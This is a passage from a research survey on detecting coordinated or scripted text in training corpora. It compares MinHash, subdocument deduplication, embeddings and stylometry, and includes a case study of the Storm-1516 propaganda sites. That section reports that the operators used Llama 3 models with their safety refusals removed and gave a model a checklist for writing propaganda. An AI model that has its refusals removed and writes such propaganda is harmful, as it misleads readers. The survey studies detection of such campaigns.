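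The evidence on accuracy is narrower. PUFFER reproduced the decisions of a conventional LSH index without a false positive, but the test used only near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9 and unrelated documents with a similarity of zero. The result therefore confirms that the index applies the banding rule correctly, though the test did not measure how well the rule works on pairs with similarities between zero and 0.9.

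In the complete run, the share of documents removed rose from about 2% of the first batch to about 40% of the last, as each batch was compared with a longer history. The documents came from the Olmo 3 data pool, which had already been deduplicated, but copies left in separate shards probably account for many of the removals. Some may also be false positives, because PUFFER removes a document after a single shared key, and a page that loosely resembles hundreds of others has hundreds of chances to share one. Someone would have to read a sample of the removed pages to find out how many were false positives.

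Bore and colleagues replace the buckets with a graph that links similar documents, so the program can follow the links to find the documents most like a new one. At 30 million documents, their system found 94% to 97% of the duplicates that IBM's LSH pipeline found, and ran up to eight times as fast. On Common Crawl, it found 97% of them. The graph probably finds at least 89% of all near-duplicates there, since IBM's pipeline had itself found 92% on the smaller sample. The system's weakness is that it needs a lot of memory. When Yang and colleagues built a stand-in for it, the stand-in passed their limit of 900 gibibytes at about 449 million documents.

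### Why scripted passages survive deduplication

These recall figures all apply to whole documents that resemble each other. MinHash detects plain reprints very well. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model trained on data from 99 Common Crawl archives, found that the smallest duplicate clusters typically contained copies with minor differences in formatting or wording.

MinHash can miss a script that appears inside longer pages. The 500-word script on a 2,500-word page had a Jaccard similarity of 0.20 to that page, but deduplication usually has no copy of the script by itself, so it compares one such page with another. If the remaining 2,000 words differ, the two pages share 496 shingles out of 4,496, and their similarity is only 0.11. With 14 bands of 8, the chance that they become a candidate pair is about 1 in 3.3 million.

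If forty newspapers each surround the same script with their own text, their pages form 780 pairs. The chance that at least one of those pairs becomes a candidate is below 1 in 4,000, so a pipeline would almost certainly keep all forty pages. It would keep only one page if the papers printed the script alone.

A small amount of other text can hide a script. Two pages of equal length reach a similarity of 0.8 only if the shared passage makes up about 89% of each, so a local introduction and a few reader comments could be enough to bring them below 0.8. Edit distance doesn't help either, because turning one page into the other would require changing most of it.

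*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much repetition remains after MinHash. The Tencent team ran MinHash across an entire corpus, split the surviving documents into lines or sentences, and counted how often each piece occurred, treating pieces that differed only in their numbers as identical.

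| Occurrences of the piece | Share of text, by line | Share of text, by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 54.2% | 42.9% |
| 2 to 4 times | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| More than 20 times | 11.1% | 16.7% |

Roughly half of the text therefore still had a duplicate somewhere. Most of this duplicated text is unlikely to be scripted. When the team read examples, the most frequent pieces were mainly menus, copyright notices, advertisements and other templates, while the rarer repeats included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted material. Frequency alone can't identify a script, because one that ran in three newspapers would repeat about as often as the quotations, and one that ran in forty would repeat about as often as the copyright notices.

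*Olmo 3* also found repeated text that remained after exact and MinHash deduplication. Removing repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, or about 80 English words, cut the remaining text by 14% but reduced the number of documents only from 9.8 to 9.7 billion. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, MinHash removed only 0.225% of the corpus, measured in bytes. A containment test after deduplication found that about 6% of 2,944 sampled documents were at least half contained in the rest of the corpus.

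Repetition that gets past deduplication can still affect a model. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that models trained on deduplicated text memorized less overall, but that deduplication did not reduce memorization of strings that had originally occurred more than about 100 times. The researchers suspect that some copies escaped removal.

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found that ten altered copies of a sequence left a stronger trace in a model than one exact copy. The researchers replaced about a third of the tokens in the altered copies, planted them in the training data, and measured how well they could tell that the model had seen the original. The score was 0.68 for the ten altered copies, 0.59 for one exact copy, and 0.90 for ten exact copies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

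### Searching below the level of the document

Lowering the similarity threshold would find more of these passages, but Wang and colleagues warn that it would also remove documents that share only a little text and are otherwise unique. They and others instead look for repeated parts within documents, an approach called subdocument deduplication.

Suffix arrays, the sorted lists of text positions that Lee and colleagues used, can find a repeated passage wherever it starts, but at this scale they usually run on separate shards of the data. If a passage has C copies spread at random over N shards, the probability that a given copy is alone in its shard is (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1). *Olmo 3* used 57 shards for this stage. At that number, a given copy would be alone 93% of the time if the passage appeared on five pages, and about half the time if it appeared on forty. The search would therefore mostly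 miss a script that only a few outlets carried.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using a simpler unit. Their program cuts each document at paragraph, line or sentence breaks, joins pieces shorter than 32 characters to their neighbours, and computes one hash for each piece. The work of counting equal hashes is easy to divide among many machines, so the program can count every copy wherever it is stored. But it misses a repeated passage that starts in the middle of a piece, and changing one word gives a sentence a new hash. If an editor changed three sentences of a 30-sentence script, the other 27 would still match, as long as the breaks fell in the same places.

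Wang and colleagues tested the method on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. MinHash reduced it from 6.28 trillion to 1.01 trillion tokens, and the subdocument stage reduced it further to 905 billion. Models trained on the three versions averaged 51.89, 51.51 and 52.90 on eight benchmarks. Using suffix arrays instead of the new method gave 52.79, too close to 52.90 to show which is better. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), adding a search for shared 13-token strings to exact matching and MinHash raised a small model's average score from 48.20% to 49.15%. These tests suggest that removing repeated passages at least doesn't harm a model's abilities, but benchmark scores don't measure recall, the share of copied passages that the program finds.

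Near-duplicates don't have to be removed. *Institutional Books* (2026), a collection of digitized books, searched 1.39 billion paragraphs for them and generally marked them in place, leaving that decision to users of the data. These marks are far more useful to an investigator than a cleaned corpus because they show which documents share a paragraph.

The Beam developers use containment to keep test questions out of the training data, much as Xu and colleagues used it to find leaked questions. They remove any document that contains at least 30% of a question's distinct 13-token sequences. The same program could search longer pages for known scripts, but it would only match unbroken runs of 13 tokens, so replacing every thirteenth token of a script would bring its score to zero.

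## What do embeddings find that word matching misses?

Word matching fails when a copy shares few unbroken runs of words with the original, which can happen when an editor cuts and rewrites an article or when a scan is bad. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a set of open models, warns that its search for leaked test questions, which starts from shared eight-token sequences, won't find paraphrased or translated items.

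An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar vectors. Researchers compare embeddings by cosine similarity, as they do n-gram counts. But the numbers in an embedding don't stand for particular phrases, so two texts can score highly without sharing a sentence. The network's training determines which texts count as similar. A network trained to recognise similar meanings may match two reporters' independent accounts of the same flood, a mistake that word matching seldom makes.

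### How a network learns what a copy is

A bi-encoder processes each document separately. It produces one vector for each token and averages them into a single vector for the document. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, by Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), describes a bi-encoder built to find copies. The researchers started with a network that others had trained on over a billion sentence pairs with similar meanings, then trained it further on about 36,000 pairs of newspaper articles from the same source and about 38,000 pairs from different sources.

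This second stage is called contrastive training. The program measures the distance d between two vectors, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and gives each pair a penalty:

- For two copies, the penalty is d².
- For two articles from different sources, it is (0.2 − d)² if d is below 0.2, and zero otherwise.

Two copies with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are 0.3 apart, so their penalty is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Unrelated articles should be at least 0.2 apart. Two with a similarity of 0.9 are only 0.1 apart, which is 0.1 too close, so their penalty is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The program repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce these penalties, which moves copies together and pushes unrelated articles apart until they reach the 0.2 minimum.

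Randomly paired articles are too easy to tell apart to teach the network much. About two-thirds of the pairs from different sources were therefore hard negatives, which share many n-grams, such as two news agencies' reports of the same event.

After training, the program computes a vector for every article, finds each article's nearest neighbours, and links any two whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Linked articles form a cluster. Because one wrong link can join two clusters, Silcock and colleagues also ran community detection, which splits clusters whose parts are connected by only a few links.

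A cross-encoder reads two documents together and gives the pair a single score. It can compare the details of the two texts directly, but it must run once for every pair. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) estimates that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 65 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), because there are nearly 50 million pairs. Embedding the sentences separately, as a bi-encoder does, took about five seconds. Silcock and colleagues therefore used a method called re-ranking, in which the bi-encoder picks out promising pairs and the cross-encoder scores only those.

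### The NEWS-COPY test

Researchers seldom know how many copies a method has missed, because nobody can read a whole corpus to find them. Silcock and colleagues avoided this problem by using old newspaper articles. For much of the twentieth century, over half the content of American local newspapers came from news agencies and syndicates. Agency stories soon went stale, so newspapers printed them within a narrow range of dates. Annotators could therefore find every copy by comparing only articles published at about the same time.

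The resulting dataset, NEWS-COPY, has 27,210 articles from 973 newspapers and 122,876 pairs of copies. Part of it is training material from 1920 to 1977. The rest is every usable front-page article from four randomly chosen days, two in 1930 and one each in 1955 and 1974. A loose n-gram search found groups of possible copies. Student assistants split groups that were wrong, merged those that belonged together, and checked every article left over. On 8,512 pairs that more than one person labelled, they agreed 98.1% of the time (kappa 0.91).

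Two articles counted as copies if they came from the same original, no matter how much an editor had cut them or the scanning software had garbled them. Separate reports of the same event did not count, nor did an updated story and its earlier version.

These news stories were syndicated, not scripted, but they pose the same technical problem because many outlets published edited versions of one original. Regional agency bureaus edited the stories, and local papers shortened them to fit. Pairs of copies had an average Jaccard similarity of only 30% on three-word sequences and 23% on five-word sequences, and 19% of pairs shared no ten-word sequence.

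Silcock and colleagues scored each method with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the method's clusters with the annotators'. The plain Rand index is the share of article pairs on which the two groupings agree, either by putting both articles in one cluster or by keeping them apart. The test set, which combines 1930 and 1974, has about 101 million pairs, and only 54,996 of them are copies. A method that put every article in its own cluster would find no copies but still agree with the annotators on 99.95% of pairs. The adjusted index subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the result, so this method would score 0 and perfect clusters would score 100.

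| Method | Whole test set | 1930 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash with LSH | 73.7 | 57.8 | 85.7 |
| Full n-gram comparison | 75.0 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| Bi-encoder | 91.5 | 86.1 | 95.7 |
| Bi-encoder with re-ranking | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.7 |

The bi-encoder clearly outperformed the n-gram comparison, and the cross-encoder added only about two points. But much of the bi-encoder's advantage came from handling bad scans better. On the 1930 articles, it beat the full n-gram comparison by 41 points. On the 1974 articles, where the scanned text was cleaner, the gap was only 7 points. Running a spelling corrector first also raised the n-gram comparison's overall score from 75.0 to 81.1. Ordinary web pages are not scans, so the 1974 results are probably the better guide to them.

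The n-gram methods also had two disadvantages. They used Jaccard similarity, which works less well than containment for detecting shortened copies. And Silcock and colleagues could tune little more than the methods' thresholds and sequence lengths, whereas they trained the bi-encoder on about 74,000 labelled pairs from the same kind of newspaper.

Without the extra training on those labelled pairs, the original sentence model scored only 70.0, below even MinHash. A bi-encoder for scripted text will probably need labelled pairs of scripted articles too. The Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research traced to government scripts might supply them, but none of these studies has tested a bi-encoder on such text.

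### Ten million articles, then modern news

Silcock and colleagues next ran the bi-encoder and MinHash on 10 million historical articles, about 19 gigabytes of text.

| | Bi-encoder | MinHash with LSH |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 11 h 45 min | 3 h 40 min |
| Distinct reprinted articles found | 810,080 | 486,460 |
| Average copies of each | 6.41 | 11.55 |

In the hand-labelled data, the average reprinted article appeared 6.3 times, so the bi-encoder's clusters are about the right size and the MinHash clusters are probably too large. Both methods placed a similar number of articles in clusters, about 5.2 million and 5.6 million (the product of the last two rows), so MinHash seems to have gone wrong mainly by merging unrelated articles. This is unsurprising, because the researchers used the lenient setting of 15 bands of 2.

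The bi-encoder also worked fairly well on text it hadn't been trained on. Silcock and colleagues applied it to about 13 million modern articles from RealNews. The lenient MinHash setting now flagged 40 times as many pairs as the bi-encoder, many of them wrong, so they switched to a strict setting that required a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 on ten-word sequences. The bi-encoder found 323,913 clusters, compared with 30,844 for the strict MinHash search.

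The researchers then checked random samples of about 50 clusters that only one method had found. In these samples, 20% of the bi-encoder's clusters were wrong, compared with 44% of MinHash's. Because the samples were small, the bi-encoder's true error rate could easily be 10% or 30%. But the bi-encoder alone found 307,080 clusters and MinHash alone found 7,195, which suggests roughly 246,000 correct clusters for the bi-encoder and 4,000 for MinHash.

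The strict setting was bound to miss edited copies, which explains part of this gap. The RealNews articles also came from C4, where repeated three-sentence passages had already been deleted. That deletion would have removed many of the plain reprints that MinHash finds best. The test is convincing evidence that edited copies remain in a cleaned news corpus, but it is weaker evidence about the best MinHash could do, because it included only a very lenient setting and a very strict one.

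### One event or one source?

Silcock and colleagues examined 50 apparent false matches that the bi-encoder made on NEWS-COPY. In 48 of them, the two articles covered the same story but came from different agencies or were different reports from the same agency. The annotators had mislabelled the other two pairs.

One such pair of articles described a house fire in Frederick, Colorado, in January 1930. Both reported that seven people died: a Mrs. Martinez, her five children, and a miner who tried to rescue them. In one article the miner ran to the building and shouted to wake the family, while in the other he broke in through a window. The children's ages also differed. A human reader can tell that two reporters wrote these accounts, but the articles' vectors were close because the people, place and events were the same.

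Updated stories cause a similar problem. Two Associated Press reports on a minimum-wage bill gave the same vote count and new rates, but one was a rewrite of the other, and the annotators treated them as different articles. For someone looking for scripts, matching them may not be a serious mistake, because both came from the same agency. Matching two agencies' reports of a fire is worse, because it makes independent reporting look like copying.

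Whether a match is wrong can depend on the purpose of the search. *American Stories* (Dell, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) clustered article embeddings to find which news stories received the most coverage each year. For that purpose, two independent accounts of the same fire belong in one cluster. Coordinated texts need not share any wording, so an investigator looking for them might also want to see such matches. But every major event produces hundreds of similar articles without any coordination, so such a cluster is at most a reason to look further.

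Dates can help remove some unwanted clusters. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Newswire*, ran the same bi-encoder on 138 million front-page articles and found many local templates, such as football rosters and church schedules. These recurred on many dates, often in the same newspaper, whereas copies of an agency story usually appeared within hours of each other. Simple rules based on dates and newspaper names removed the templates. These rules would not separate two agencies' reports of the same fire, because those also appear within hours of each other.

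### Semantic deduplication

At the speed of the 10-million-article run, one GPU could embed 5 billion documents in about six months, and a company could divide that work among many machines. But comparing every pair of vectors would take about 88 years.

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) proposed a shortcut in *SemDeDup*:

1. A network computes an embedding for each document.
2. A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into thousands of clusters of similar items.
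3. The program compares pairs only within each cluster and marks those above a similarity threshold as duplicates.
4. It keeps one document from each group of duplicates and removes the rest.

With 50,000 clusters of equal size, the comparisons would take about 15 hours instead of 88 years, not counting the time needed for clustering. But the program never compares two copies that fall into different clusters. In a test on 440 million images, the procedure took about 110 GPU hours, under 1% of the time needed to train a model on them.

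The results for text were more modest. Abbas and colleagues trained small language models on different versions of C4. A model trained on the 80% of documents that SemDeDup kept did about as well as one trained on the 96% that an n-gram method kept. At strict thresholds, SemDeDup mostly removed templates in which a name or place had changed, but at looser ones it also removed advertisements for Nike shoes that had little wording in common.

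That is acceptable when the aim is to save computing time. Abbas and colleagues decided how much data to keep, then adjusted the threshold until that much remained. A threshold set this way does not indicate how likely two documents are to share a source, so a SemDeDup match needs a further check before it can be treated as evidence of copying.

The method is now easy to obtain because NVIDIA includes it in its data-preparation software, although this step requires GPUs. In *ManufactuBERT* (2025), MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80% of the documents from a manufacturing corpus. The method is still far from universal. For example, the pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* has no embedding stage.

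*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, is the largest recent comparison. It started with 23.29 billion filtered English web documents. MinHash reduced them to 7.97 billion, and a semantic stage then removed 19.4% of those, leaving 6.42 billion. The pages that MinHash missed and the semantic stage caught were mostly templates, such as salary calculators for different states, and repeat captures of a page that had changed slightly.

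Li and colleagues also measured how often high similarity was misleading by having OpenAI's GPT-4o judge pairs in different bands of cosine similarity. The middle column gives the share of matches that were wrong when one match was enough to mark a document as a duplicate.

| Cosine similarity | Wrong, single match | Wrong, combined matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
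| 0.95 to 0.96 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

More than a third of the matches were wrong even at a similarity of 0.99. One reason may be that MinHash had already removed the most obvious copies, if the pairs came from the remaining documents. The researchers also note that specialist documents cluster closely because they share a lot of terminology. These figures depend on how GPT-4o classified duplicates, but they strongly suggest that a cosine of 0.99 does not mean 99% certainty. The scale also varies between networks. One of the four that Li and colleagues tried was overly sensitive to how documents began, and over 40% of its high-similarity matches were wrong.

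The last column shows the effect of requiring more evidence. Each match adds 2 to 8 points to a document's score, depending on the similarity, and the program removes the document only if the score reaches 10. This reduces errors, but a single match is never enough, so the program is likely to miss a script that only two sites carried.

Larger corpora make close matches more common. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, embedded about 190 million educational web documents and measured each one's similarity to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. In samples of more than about 10 million documents, the average similarity rose faster than expected from the trend in smaller samples. The measurement does not show how many of these neighbours were copies, but a similarity threshold that works on one day's newspapers could flag many more independently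 written pairs in a full web crawl.

### Checking the matches, and reading long pages

A language model can replace the cross-encoder and judge the pairs that an embedding search finds. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data for reworded versions of test questions, then had a Gemini model judge samples of the closest matches. In a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that people had rejected, but it missed up to 30% of the pairs in which one problem was part of the other.

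The researchers then ran standard word-matching methods on the confirmed pairs. MinHash combined with 13-token matching caught fewer than 0.1% of them. The best single method, which looked for shared strings of 50 characters, caught 6.5% of the pairs for one set of programming problems and 0.3% for another.

These numbers are lopsided partly because every pair came from an embedding search, so the test could not reveal copies that only word matching would find. The judge also counted two texts as duplicates if they posed the same task, regardless of who wrote them. For example, a test problem and a training document both asked for a function to flatten a nested list, an exercise that programmers often write independently. The study shows that embeddings find equivalent content that word matching misses, but it does not establish that anyone copied that content.

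Embeddings also have trouble with a script inside a longer page, which was MinHash's main weakness. Silcock and colleagues' bi-encoder reads only the first 512 tokens of a document (roughly 400 English words), so a script further down has no effect on the vector. In 15 of 50 pairs of copies that it missed, one article lacked its opening paragraphs.

*ManufactuBERT* includes the whole page by splitting a long document into pieces of 512 tokens, embedding each piece, and averaging the results. But a 500-word script then contributes only about a twentieth of the average for a 10,000-word page. Storing a separate vector for each piece would avoid this dilution but leave many more vectors to search.

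Spiesberger and colleagues embedded their text in chunks, which took about two days on eight powerful H100 GPUs. At that rate, embedding the 46 terabytes of text that infini-gram mini made searchable would take about a year on the same GPUs. A smaller network would be faster, and an investigator who already has a suspicious script could first narrow the corpus by date or subject.

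## Can writing style reveal a common source behind different texts?

Stylometry infers authorship from writing habits, such as short sentences or a preference for "but" over "however". If a press office writes a different article on a different subject for each of forty websites, the articles may share neither the wording that MinHash detects nor the content that embeddings compare, but they may still share the writer's habits.

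### Which habits a program counts

Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are useful because they occur in texts on any subject and writers give them little thought. Programs also measure sentence lengths and count punctuation marks, sequences of parts of speech, and character n-grams, which are runs of n characters. A run of three characters can capture a word ending, a short function word, or a comma and the space after it.

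*The effect of author set size and data size in authorship attribution* (Luyckx and Daelemans, 2011) compared many such features on student essays in Dutch and English and found that runs of two or three characters usually worked best. But the most useful runs depended on the writers. Of the 100 best runs for telling one pair of students apart, only about 5 were also among the top 100 for another pair. A program therefore has to relearn which habits separate the writers for each new set.

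### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows published the best-known classical method, Delta, in 2002. Researchers still use it, for example in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026). Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, set out the calculation:

1. Take the n most frequent words in a collection of texts. Burrows used 150.
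2. For each word, find p, its share of all the words in a text.
3. Convert p to a z-score, z = (p − μ) / σ, where μ is the word's average share across the collection and σ is its standard deviation.
4. Average the absolute differences between the two texts' z-scores: Δ = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ⁽¹⁾ − zᵢ⁽²⁾|.

The third step stops very common words from dominating the result. Here is an example with three words and invented figures:

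| Word | Average share | Standard deviation | Unsigned text | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0% | 0.5 points | 6.5% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| of | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| but | 0.5% | 0.1 points | 0.4% | 0.45% | 0.6% |

The unsigned text has z-scores of 1, 1 and −1, and Writer A has 0.6, 0.5 and −0.5. The Delta between them is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.47. Writer B's Delta is 1.83, so the method picks A. It would pick one of the two even if a third person had written the text. This is a serious drawback on the web, where nobody can list all the possible authors.

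### How much text, and how many suspects?

*Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (Eder, 2017) tested Delta and two other methods on 100 English novels by 33 authors. Eder set aside one novel at a time, drew random words from it, and checked whether the program could identify its author. His earlier work had suggested a minimum of 5,000 words. In the new test, fewer than 2,000 were enough for writers with a distinctive style, such as Henry James, but the program never identified the author of Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona*, however many words it had. An investigator can't know beforehand whether an anonymous text will be easy to attribute or impossible.

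News articles are much shorter than this. An investigator could pool ten or twenty of them, but only by assuming that they have the same author, which is what the investigator is trying to find out.

Luyckx and Daelemans worked with shorter samples. Their largest test used essays by 145 students, each roughly 1,400 words on the same documentary. The researchers trained a program on nine-tenths of each essay, then tested whether it could identify who wrote the remaining text, about 140 words.

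| Candidate authors | Correct | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 5 | 51% | 20% |
| 10 | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 32% | 5% |
| 50 | 18% | 2% |
| 145 | 11% | 0.7% |

With 145 candidates, the program did about 15 times better than guessing but was still wrong nine times out of ten. Newer methods do better. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, cites an accuracy of about 85% for a method that has a language model compare film reviews and blog posts, but with only ten candidates. A web page could have many more.

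### Author embeddings

A neural network can learn which writing habits to look for. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, which uses contrastive training like the bi-encoder for newspaper copies, but its matching pairs are two collections of documents by the same person. In training, the program takes 32 tokens from each of up to 16 documents in a collection and combines these excerpts into one vector of 512 numbers. Collections by the same author should end up with similar vectors.

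The researchers trained separate versions on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction, then tested each version on all three, using authors it hadn't seen in training. The table shows how often the correct match was among the eight most similar collections. The Amazon test included 35,000 authors and the fan fiction test included 16,456.

| Tested on | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Amazon | Trained on fan fiction |
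|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 65.6% | 23.7% | 12.1% |
| Amazon | 68.9% | 82.5% | 28.9% |
| Fan fiction | 41.6% | 36.4% | 50.9% |

These results are impressive for so many candidates, but they depend heavily on the training text. Rivera Soto and colleagues concluded that such models "are not universal". Some of the success on Amazon probably comes from subject matter, because a person who reviews fishing rods is likely to review more of them. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) cautions that separating style completely from topic "may be beyond reach".

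LUAR also works better with several documents per author. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested it on blogs and measured its AUC, the chance that a random pair of texts by the same author looks more similar than a random pair by different authors. The AUC was 0.76 with one post per author and 0.96 with five.

A method with a high AUC can still perform poorly in a large search. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 methods across several languages and genres. The best AUC for deciding whether two texts shared an author was 0.968. But when the methods had to find a matching text in a collection, the best one put it in the top five only 25.8% of the time. With an AUC of 0.968, a wrong candidate outscores the right one about 3% of the time, so in a search with 10,000 wrong candidates, roughly 300 would rank above the right one.

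### Why scripted news is a hard case

Eder notes that genre, period or translation can hide an author's habits. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of genre by searching texts by tens of thousands of authors for those written by the same person in different genres. In one case, the two texts were instructions for a curtain tie-back and a news report on an earthquake. On documents with a median length of 581 words, LUAR ranked a correct match in its top eight results 7.2% of the time. A much larger model trained to ignore subject matter did so 48.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for an ordinary sentence embedding.

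News adds the problem of house style, because editors make different reporters sound alike. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a program given five or ten articles by a journalist could pick out more of that journalist's work from a set in which the journalist had written half the articles. The paper reports F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. Comparing embeddings scored about 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. Giving a language model style measurements to reason about raised the score to between 0.62 and 0.65, which is still below the 0.67 that a program would score, under the usual definition of F1, by flagging every article.

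A script may also have no single author. Several officials might draft it, a translator might rework it, and an editor at each newspaper might cut it to fit. The style of the printed version then reflects all of them. Unrelated writers who use the same stock official phrases may also look like one person.

A more modest test that might work better is to check whether an article is unlike everything else in its own newspaper but resembles articles that also stand out in thirty other papers. If so, the articles are more likely to share an outside source. None of these studies has tried this on scripted news.

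### The Storm-1516 articles

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of style in a known campaign. It examines Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads false or slanted stories, largely through a network of imitation news sites called CopyCop. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, exposed many of the sites in 2025. The study compares 2,646 French articles, collected from 84 of those sites before they shut down, with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from 12 sources belonging to the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. Both sets date from December 2024 to December 2025.

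The researchers measured vagueness with VAGO, a program that looks up words in a fixed list. A sentence's vagueness score is its number of vague words divided by its total number of words, so a 20-word sentence containing "many" and "good" scores 0.1. The subjectivity score counts only words of degree or judgement, such as those two. The objectivity score is the number of factual markers, mainly names, dates and figures, divided by the total number of factual and subjective markers. The quotation score is the share of sentences that contain a quotation.

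| Measure | Storm-1516 | Ouest-France group |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Objectivity | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Quotation score | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | nearly 10% | 2.5% |

The Storm-1516 articles were also significantly vaguer and more negative. For example, one blamed President Macron's government for worsening the economic crisis by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles. But Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the two collections differ in several ways. One is mainstream journalism written by people and the other is propaganda, probably written by a machine, so the scores can't show which of these differences matters.

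The overlap figures exclude exact duplicates, so they are strong evidence that articles within the network reused each other's sentences. However, they come from matching text rather than measuring style.

The best evidence came from a mistake by the operators, who left traces of the instructions given to a language model, or of its replies, on 50 of the 84 sites. One article opened with a ten-point checklist of instructions that the model had marked off. These included rewriting an existing article in French, removing any mention of other media, condemning Macron and Zelensky, and writing positively about Putin. The checklist helps explain the low quotation score, since removing mentions of other media from a story also removes many of its sources.

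The researchers counted 238 articles with such traces, about 9% of the collection. The count is approximate because another language model did the searching and nobody checked its results against human labels. Some of the 42 cases of stray English look doubtful. For example, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email" could have come from a website's newsletter form. The checklist is much harder to explain away, but it appeared in only one article and doesn't prove that every article followed the same ten instructions.

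Icard and colleagues then tried to identify the model. Insikt Group had attributed the articles to versions of Meta's Llama 3, two of them with safety refusals removed. Icard and colleagues used RAIDAR, a method based on the idea that a language model changes machine-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it. They had seven models rewrite every article seven times and calculated the similarity of each version to the original as 1 − (character edits / length of the longer text). A rewrite that changes 200 of 1,000 characters scores 0.8.

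All three suspected Llama models changed the Storm-1516 articles less than the newspaper articles, as predicted. Mistral and a model derived from it did too, and the difference was largest for Mistral, which Insikt Group had not suspected. Google's Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference. The results are therefore consistent with the operators having used Llama 3 but can't single it out, and they may have used Mistral models too.

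It also required a lot of computation, averaging 95.5 GPU hours per model for about 5,000 articles. At that rate, testing the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX would take about 3.6 million GPU hours per model. Searching a corpus for phrases from leaked instructions would take far less computation, but it would only catch careless operators.

### Same author, machine-written, or propagandistic?

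Style tests can help determine whether two texts have the same author, whether a machine wrote them, and whether they read like propaganda. Text from a coordinated campaign might test positive on all three, but so might uncoordinated text.

A shared author is weak evidence of a common plan because freelancers, agency reporters and syndicated columnists appear in many outlets. A campaign can also employ dozens of writers with different styles.

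Signs of machine writing are a clue to how someone produced an article. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) notes that style features learned from human authors can also help separate machine text from human text. But anyone can download Llama or Mistral, so two unconnected publishers may produce articles with the same signs. Detectors also flag some human writing as machine text.

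Developers often train propaganda classifiers by giving every article the label of its outlet, so that everything on a propaganda site counts as propaganda. *Exposing propaganda* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2024) did this with five pro-Russian sites, including RRN, and a selection of mainstream outlets. Its best models were right on 99.7% of the articles held back for testing, but those articles came from the same outlets as the training text.

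Faye and colleagues warned that the models might have learned shallow cues. The propaganda sites tended to write "Kiev" and the French newspapers "Kyiv", and "lire" ("read") was more common in the newspapers, perhaps because of links to other stories. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier classifier that performed well only on articles from outlets in its training data. Such a program may be recognising a publisher's house style, which would make it a poor tool for finding new propaganda sites, or scripts on ordinary websites.

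Even a classifier that worked on every outlet would recognise only a manner of writing, which independent writers can share. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) therefore measured propaganda and coordination separately among 10,782 highly active Twitter accounts during the 2019 British election. One coordinated group spread political propaganda, but another consisted of harmless grassroots activists protesting for women's rights. The researchers identified both groups by looking at which posts the accounts retweeted, without analysing the writing.

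## How can central scripting be told apart from ordinary syndication?

Forty websites might publish the same 500 words because the text comes from an agency story, a company's press release, a statute, a Bible passage or a government script. Word matching, MinHash and embeddings could all group the forty pages together, but they wouldn't show why the sites published the same text.

Dates settle the easiest cases. People quote statutes and scripture year after year, so copies turn up in every crawl. A news script usually appears everywhere within a day, but so do agency stories and press releases. A press release is especially hard to tell from a script because its author often hopes that outlets will print it as their own. The main difference is that an editor can reject a press release but not a script.

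### Copying without orders

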